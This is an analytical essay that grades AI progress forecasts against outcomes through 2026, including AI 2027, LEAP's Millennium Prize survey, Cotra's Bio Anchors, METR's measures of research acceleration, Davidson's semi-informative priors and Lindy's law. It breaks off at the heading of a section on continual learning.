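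*AI 2027*, the most aggressive well-known scenario, was too slow on revenue but too fast on most other measures. Five researchers published the scenario in April 2025. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The researchers calculated in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), and moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. Todd later estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

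Company leaders' predictions did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

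The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The ledger's editors picked the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and a prediction that comes true a few months late counts as a complete miss. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's prediction was about code in general, so it was still wrong, but less wrong than Musk's.

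### The Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems are the closest available test of the reasoning about famous problems. All seven are well known, six were still open in 2025, and a correct solution would be very hard to dispute.

LEAP's organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving it, and 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts.

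On 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth flow could become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science, and a computer checked the proof. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

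The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, also relying heavily on AI. The dispute is about credit, and on either account AI did at least as much as LEAP's question required.

A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis next, in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected spacing, and it may be the best-known problem in mathematics. AI had now helped to settle two of the six open problems within three months, but both successes came from the same generation of models, so they count for less than two independent surprises.

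#### How wrong were the forecasts?

LEAP's resolution rule makes the panel's error look larger than it was. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Its only previous award took more than seven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. OpenAI's proof can't meet the condition before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and forecasters who gave it a low probability will score well.

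One can still estimate when the panel expected a proof. Linear interpolation between 20% at the end of 2030 and 60% at the end of 2040 gives a 50% chance by mid-2038. Subtracting two years for the Clay rule gives mid-2036, nearly eleven years after the survey. The proof came after one year, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 0.09. If the experts had allowed seven years for the institute's approval, the ratio would be about 0.17, which is still a very large error.

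| Forecast | Made | Median or stated date for a solution | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | About mid-2036, after allowing for the Clay rule | 0.09 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | January to July 2026 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The first row comes from Todd, who reports that more than a thousand AI researchers answered a question about AI solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem. The last row is a remark by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems and would know within a year or a year and a half. Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else, but many panellists ignored it or dismissed it as corporate promotion. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but a competitor published first.

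At least one expert's dismissal proved wrong, as Rutherford's had. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The statement gave no date, so its ratio can't be calculated. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted this progress, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Forecasters on Metaculus were also slow to adjust. In mid-2026 the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and they had to allow time for a journal to publish the proof.

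#### What the experts were thinking

Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities argued from the record. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the institute chose them. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution within *t* years would be

chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures nearly match the panel's 10% and 20%. That may be partly coincidence, since the panel was thinking about AI in particular and about the Clay rule. But for the near future, the median expert gave roughly the probability one would get by assuming that nothing about mathematics would change.

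Others doubted that AI could solve a Millennium problem. One mathematician wrote that AI could apply known techniques but showed no sign of deep creativity. Several people argued that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, so an Olympiad gold medal was little evidence that AI could solve the harder kind. This was a sensible argument, and Todd had believed something similar, giving only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

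A few panellists argued that companies had little reason to pay for this kind of mathematics, because it is far harder than most profitable work. People who expected a quick solution replied that companies value mathematics for its prestige and its use in research, and that a computer can check the answers. OpenAI later put thousands of agents on one problem, though the panellists may have been right about the profits.

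The result strongly supports the claim that experts are too pessimistic in this one field, but it is weaker evidence that fame made the difference. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, most of which few people could name. If those problems were solved just as suddenly, the most likely explanation is that AI got much better at mathematics in general.

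### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argues that forecasters who underestimated AI's scores may still have overestimated what it could do at work. Naam mainly criticizes the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR publishes. METR times how long software tasks take a skilled programmer, then estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete 50% or 80% of the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

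*AI 2027* used this scale for its forecasts. In its scenario, AI would by now be completing tasks that take a person months. LEAP's panel was far more cautious, and most of its members expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that AI reached that level in April, so by METR's measure the panel underestimated the pace of progress.

Naam compares these numbers with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. On real work inside the companies, AI has an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

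Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the particular software. Somebody who works on it every day might finish up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR counts as two hours could take an OpenAI engineer twelve minutes. Allowing for the full factor of ten leaves a three- or fourfold gap for the estimates from benchmarks, but still more than a tenfold gap for *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark tasks and real ones might differ a great deal.

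The rest probably reflects the tasks. METR needs self-contained tasks that are easy to grade. Lee points out that real work often involves other people, unclear goals and results that colleagues judge differently. The measurement is also very uncertain for the best models, because they can do nearly everything in the test. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time on software tasks is a low bar and shows nothing about work outside software.

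Naam's evidence also has limits. It covers AI research at two companies, which is some of the hardest work people give AI, and employees may assign longer or more unusual tasks as the models improve. That would hold down the success rate even as AI became more useful. Most forecasters also made no predictions about OpenAI's internal tasks, so this evidence is more a reason to interpret their forecasts carefully than a sign that the forecasts were wrong.

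Other evidence from inside a company suggests faster progress than experts expected. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR and Anthropic measured the improvement with an index of benchmark scores, so the result doesn't address Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

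Customers spent far more on AI in 2025 and 2026 than nearly all forecasters expected. This result is harder to dismiss because customers were paying for real work. Evidently, a tool can be worth a lot of money even if it reliably does only short tasks.

How long the gap will matter depends on how fast AI improves at real tasks. If the length of the real tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would make up a hundredfold difference in a little over two years. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap was widening. Five months of data from one company is limited evidence of a trend.

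## What did AI forecasters fail to allow for?

Most forecasters expected lower benchmark scores and less revenue than AI companies achieved in 2025 and 2026. If the reasoning about well-funded problems is right, the most likely cause is that they underestimated spending. This is usually impossible to check, because people who give a date rarely say how much spending they assumed. Ajeya Cotra included her spending assumptions in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, and others have since compared her assumptions with what happened.

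### The Bio Anchors forecast

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and how soon developers would have that much. To estimate the amount, she took a weighted average of several guesses, or "anchors". One was that an AI as smart as a person might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. OpenAI had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020.

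For the second part she needed a growth rate. Developers can train a better model by spending more, by buying cheaper computing power, or by finding algorithms that achieve more with each operation. These gains multiply:

*g* = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Each term is a yearly multiple, so 1.3 means growth of 30%, and *g* is the growth in "effective" computation. If AGI needs *N* times as much effective computation as today's best model, and growth is steady, then

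years to AGI = log(*N*) ÷ log(*g*)

Cotra's median date was about 2053. Nobody can score that date yet, but we can check the assumptions behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of her assumptions with measurements from Epoch AI. She was close on both spending and the price of computation, so in 2020 she had more or less foreseen the data centres that companies are building now. She left out a smaller factor, which was that companies would let each training run last longer. Her serious mistake was to expect the efficiency of algorithms to grow by about 30% a year, when it grew by about 200%, roughly tripling each year.

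That mistake makes a large difference to the forecast. Epoch AI measured 3.6-fold annual growth in raw computing power for training. Combined with Cotra's figure for algorithms, this gives a *g* of about 4.7, while the measured value was 10.7. At the measured rate, a millionfold increase in effective computation takes 5.8 years instead of 9.0. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.65 for any *N*, because *N* cancels out. Applying that ratio crudely to the 33 years between 2020 and 2053 moves the median to about 2041, so a forecaster who predicted spending correctly can still be more than ten years too pessimistic.

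Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, which measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 they needed about 44 times less, which means that the computation required halved about every 16 months, or that efficiency grew by 68% a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not yet on training an AGI. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounted for just under a third of her error. The rest came from the study's rate being too low for the most advanced models. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

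### Did the money buy the better algorithms?

One could still argue that funding caused the error indirectly. Companies hired many more researchers and gave them far more computing power for experiments, and they found the better algorithms. On this view, Cotra allowed for spending on larger training runs but not for how the same boom would advance research.

Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the error to the task that Cotra's source used to measure algorithmic progress. Later research found that the apparent speed of this progress varies about tenfold with the task. The source used matching AlexNet, an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while many improvements remained to be found at the frontier. If this is right, the error can be explained without the funding boom.

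To tell the two explanations apart, one could measure progress on the hardest tasks of 2012 to 2019, before most of the money arrived. If efficiency was already tripling every year, the boom didn't cause the tripling. If it grew more slowly and sped up as the field gained researchers and computing power, the funding explanation becomes much more plausible.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers with little money compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each one per cent speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours, less than three years of one person's full-time work. Two of the main contributors said they spent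 most of their time on ideas that failed.

So better algorithms don't always need a huge budget. But METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and the volunteers could borrow ideas that well-funded laboratories had published. Gains on a small model may also not carry over to a large one, and only a company with a great deal of computing power can test whether they do. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

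### AI as research labour

AI companies can also use their own product to do some of the research, which vaccine makers and fusion laboratories could not. Physicists and virologists take years to train, and established scientists are slow to change topic even for large grants. By contrast, a company can start another thousand AI agents as soon as it has the computing power to run them. Better models can also do more of the research that leads to better models.

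Forecasters knew about this possibility. Tom Davidson added it to Cotra's model in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But they had little data on the size of the effect until OpenAI began publishing some in 2026. In June, its agents worked less than its human researchers. By September, they worked 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

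OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may be due to which tasks people chose to hand over.

How much this speeds up research depends on how much useful work an agent does in a day compared with a researcher. Suppose agents put in five days for each day a researcher works, and the effort elasticity is 0.5. If an agent does as much in a day as a researcher, total effort is six times as large and research goes 2.4 times as fast. If it does a fifth as much, total effort only doubles and research goes 1.4 times as fast.

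People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's pretraining researchers named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of these researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

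#### METR's study of Anthropic

The most discussed evidence comes from METR, where Cotra now works. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. In the public version of their report, they based their estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled mainly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole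 company by the same amount.

Even forecasters who expected fast progress had not expected trends to speed up in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, had given this about a 4% chance, Zvi reports. Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. People with inside information came closer. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

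Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing evidence includes a breakdown of progress by computing power, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. That breakdown would have helped show how much of Anthropic's progress came from larger computers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster (his full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

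Mother Jones reports that critics also doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic offered one of the study's authors a job during the project, which the author declined. METR takes no money from AI companies.

The acceleration may have other causes. METR says that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate look fast. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

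OpenAI's own figures show a smaller speed-up. On its version of a similar index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The comparison periods differ, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks, but anyone who takes a doubling as the rate for the whole industry is relying on one company's undisclosed data.

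### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Benchmarks change from year to year, so a measure that stays the same is useful. OpenAI published one in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

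OpenAI measured its models' loss on its internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. It began to fall much faster in 2026.

The change looks so abrupt partly because the loss had fallen so little just before it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss understates OpenAI's progress in those years, which came mostly from work done after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason at length. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which may affect the comparison with the oldest models.

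OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and partly to automation. If that is right, the spending sped up progress, but with a delay. A trend usually includes the effect of past spending, but forecasters who extended this trend in 2025 would have missed the effect of investments that had not yet produced results.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown what the models could do. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Cotra's method has the same gap, because it predicts how much effective computation developers will have but relies on a guess about how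 much is enough. Forecasters can now estimate the inputs fairly well, but they still have no reliable way to predict from them when a particular ability will appear.

### Do checkable problems simply fall first?

Perhaps AI solves problems sooner than experts predict when a computer can check the answers, because developers can then train a model on its own successes. Fame and funding may matter little. Computers can check answers in mathematics and cybersecurity competitions, and forecasters badly underestimated AI in both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train largely on the models' own successes.

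In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This matters for forecasts of AI-driven acceleration because METR's index also consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

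However, some checkable tasks have turned out to be hard. Attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun are judged by time, yet when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to beat the record, the best two improved on it by only about 1% and 1.5%. People had already spent nearly two years improving that record, so the remaining gains were probably difficult. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Code is generally easier to test than writing is to judge, so if only checkability mattered, the agents would have done better on the coding tasks, unless staff gave them only the easier writing.

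Simple questions about pictures are another exception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance on each of four questions gets all four right only 89% of the time. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The test was built from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it shows where models are weak but not how common those weaknesses are.

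AI has probably also improved at work without checkable answers. OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave to agents, including writing and analysis that are hard to grade automatically. The rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. This gain probably didn't all come from checkable work, although changes in what people delegate may account for some of it. TechRadar notes that agents still struggle with research judgment. Checkability helps explain why AI advanced so early in mathematics, but it doesn't neatly divide the problems AI can solve from those it can't.

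## Can past cases tell us when AI's remaining problems will be solved?

No past case closely matches AGI, but forecasters have still tried to use history to predict when it will arrive. Scott Alexander used little more than the time since the last big advance. Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, also used the record of other ambitious technologies. Both calculations are short enough to check by hand, and they give very different answers.

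### Lindy's law

Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten relies on Lindy's law, which the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named after an anecdote about the careers of comedians. After *t* years, the law puts the chance of waiting more than *s* further years at *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance of success within *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). To find the point at which this chance reaches 25%, we solve

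*s*/(*t* + *s*) = 1/4, so 4*s* = *t* + *s*, and *s* = *t*/3

This is how Alexander got three years for a successor to the nine-year-old transformer. He dates deep learning to 2010, so it was sixteen years old when he wrote, and the same calculation gives a little over five years.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains several ways to derive the rule. One, from the physicist Richard Gott, treats today as a random moment in the whole wait. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of it, in which case no more than *t*/3 years remain, where *t* is the number of years waited so far.

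Another derivation of Lindy's law assumes that the yearly chance of success, *k*, is constant but unknown. Each year without success makes a high value of *k* less likely. If every value from 0 to some maximum *K* seemed equally likely at the start, the average chance that the problem is still unsolved after *t* years is about 1/(*Kt*) once *t* is large. Dividing the figure for *t* + *s* years by the figure for *t* years gives *t*/(*t* + *s*), the chance that a problem unsolved after *t* years stays unsolved for another *s*. The expected wait can grow even if the problem gets no harder, because we are learning how hard it already was.

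Gott tested his reasoning on the 44 plays running on Broadway when his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges he had calculated. The ranges are very wide, which makes this result less impressive. For a wait that has lasted nine years, the 95% range for the time remaining runs from 12 weeks to 351 years.

Ord also shows that Lindy's law can be right on average and still be useless. Suppose we guessed every year that each person's remaining life would be as long as their life so far. Half our guesses would be too high and half too low, but we would be predicting that 80-year-olds will live to 160. The rule works best when we know almost nothing except the time elapsed, and we know much more than that about AI. Alexander allows for some of this extra knowledge by expecting the next advance a little sooner than the rule predicts, and he calls the rule "a useful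 upper bound".

That goes too far, because the rule can also be too optimistic. Davidson gives the example of guessing that a month-old building will stand for another month. Most buildings last for decades, so we had reason to expect a long life from the start. Similarly, few people in 2018 would have expected something as important as the transformer to appear within a year, but under Lindy's law the odds would have been even.

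The answer also depends on which past advance the missing one resembles. Alexander's list includes models that reason at length, from 2024, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967. The 25% point is eight months away if AGI needs only another advance like the reasoning models, but about 20 years away if it needs one like the perceptron. A forecaster who doesn't know what is missing can't tell which estimate applies.

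Even after a discovery, developers need time to use it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into building bigger models, and companies now have the computers ready. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have. That timeline is plausible for ideas that work with today's chips and data. An idea that needs a new kind of data, such as long records of people at work, would probably take longer.

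### Davidson's method

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised two centuries ago. Under this rule, if something has failed to happen in *N* trials and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2). If each year since 1956, when AI became a field of research, counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2036.

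But when AI research began, the same rule would have given it a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are implausibly high, given how long ambitious research usually takes. Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a lower figure, which he calls the first-trial probability and writes as 1/*X*. He estimates it from the history of other projects.

He also has to decide how quickly failures should lower the estimate. In most of his calculations he uses one "virtual success", which means starting as if we had already seen *X* trials, one of them successful. After *m* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*X* + *m*). The chance that the next *n* trials all fail is

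(*X* + *m* − 1)/(*X* + *m*) × (*X* + *m*)/(*X* + *m* + 1) × … × (*X* + *m* + *n* − 2)/(*X* + *m* + *n* − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*X* + *m* − 1)/(*X* + *m* + *n* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within *n* more trials = *n*/(*X* + *m* + *n* − 1)

To choose *X*, Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because listing only successes introduces selection bias, he makes both an optimistic and a conservative estimate. The optimistic *X* is 50, which gives even odds of success within about 50 years. The conservative *X* is 300, which gives a 25% chance within a century.

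By 2026, AI researchers had been trying to build AGI for 70 years. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/129, or about 8%, if *X* = 50, and 10/379, or under 3%, if *X* = 300.

#### Counting effort instead of years

These figures give a year in the 1960s, when a handful of laboratories worked on AI, the same weight as a year today. We could instead count trials by effort. If the past amounts to 70 trials and the next decade will hold as much effort as all the years before it, the next decade also counts as 70 trials, and the chance with *X* = 50 rises to 70/189, or about 37%.

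Davidson rejects this method, though it is the clearest way to put a famous, well-funded problem into the formula. If effort kept growing exponentially and failing for a thousand years, a forecaster who counted this way would be just as hopeful about the next year as before. Davidson prefers to count each 1% rise in total effort as a trial, so a doubling counts the same however large the total is. In American research as a whole, effort has grown by about 4.3% a year, which doubles the total in about 16 years. A decade in which AI effort doubles would then count as about 16 ordinary years, and the 8% would rise to about 12%, not 37%.

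Davidson also tries counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. In one version with *X* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if developers spend $100 million on the largest training run by then, and 13% if they spend $100 billion. A thousandfold difference in spending therefore less than doubles the chance. Anyone who expects money to bring AGI much sooner than this must think either that each doubling of effort achieves more than Davidson assumes, or that we are already close to AGI.

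Davidson combined all three ways of counting in 2021 and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. He calculated that the central figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) derives from this a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a 50% chance only after 2100.

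His more durable conclusion is that researchers' long failure to build AGI is not enough reason to give it much less than a 5% chance by 2036. A forecaster who goes that low must have some other reason, such as a belief from the start that AGI would be extremely hard. A few decades of failure barely change the estimate of someone who always expected the work to take centuries.

#### Is research a series of repeated trials?

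The most obvious objection is that researchers don't have the same chance of success each year. They build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson accepts this and tests models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for a few decades and then slowly declines. After 20 to 50 years, it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, because by then only one step might remain.

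The chance falls a lot if we know several separate problems remain. Using Laplace's rule for each problem and counting from 1956, Davidson finds a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one problem is left, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. He warns that this assumes solving one problem would not help with the others. In AI it often does help. For example, larger language models got better at translation, programming and mathematics together.

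A more serious weakness is that Davidson deliberately ignores what AI can do. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how many people and computers were working on AI, and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to do a good part of its developers' research, so ignoring its abilities now probably makes the estimates too low.

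Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter in the twentieth century, but left this for future research. Without such a test, we can't tell whether his percentages would have been about right for other inventions.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics offers better data, because a conjecture has a date when somebody proposed it and, usually, a clear date when somebody settled it. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a study that AI Impacts began in 2014 and updated in 2020, using conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The researchers included unsolved conjectures through the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Half of the conjectures were still open after about 117 years, and the curve closely fitted a constant yearly chance of

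1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.6%, or about 1 in 170

A constant rate means that old conjectures are as likely to be solved next year as new ones, so Lindy's law doesn't hold. Lindy's law gives a ten-year-old conjecture a 9% chance of being solved in the next year, about 15 times the constant rate. However, people may remember old conjectures mainly because somebody solved them, or remember the hardest ones because they took so long. The list also contains few conjectures from the past century.

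In 2025, when the Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old, Lindy's law gave it a 1/167 chance of being solved within a year, or about 0.6%, which happened to match AI Impacts' rate. A forecaster could have found that match reassuring and been badly surprised a year later. AI helped to settle two of the six open Millennium problems in three months. At AI Impacts' rate, the chance of solving at least two in any one year would have been about 1 in 2,000, if each solution were independent.

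The rate changed because mathematicians began using AI, whose power was easy to underrate at first. In April 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). He thought the models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. An OpenAI model then disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Algorithmic Bridge, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by another model, including solutions to three further Erdős problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

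A base rate is still useful in such a field if we allow for the chance of a new tool. Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would soon raise the yearly chance of solving a famous conjecture from 0.6% to 20%. The overall chance for the next year would have been

0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.5%

That is four times the historical rate, and nearly 80% of it comes from a tool the forecaster thought unlikely. The hard part is choosing the 10%, which no table of old conjectures can supply. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did foresee the tool. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* cites his past prediction that computers would completely transform pure mathematics "during the next century". He was right about what would happen, but his window was too wide for anyone to pick a decade from it.

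### Continual learning

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, is a good test case for these methods. It is well known, companies are spending money on it, and several people have predicted when it will be solved. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, called the lack of continual learning the main reason companies can't use language models like employees. A new employee is often not much use at first but improves by noticing mistakes and learning what colleagues want. A language model can adapt during a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

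Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then leaving written notes for the next student. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and expected companies to release a "broken early version" well before that. An *AI 2027* co-author replied with even odds that AI would have this ability by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Ryan Greenblatt thought the gap between models and people was one of degree, since models already learn from success and failure but need far more examples and are worse at judging their own work.

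Some people at AI companies expected a quicker solution. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel.

#### Why it is hard

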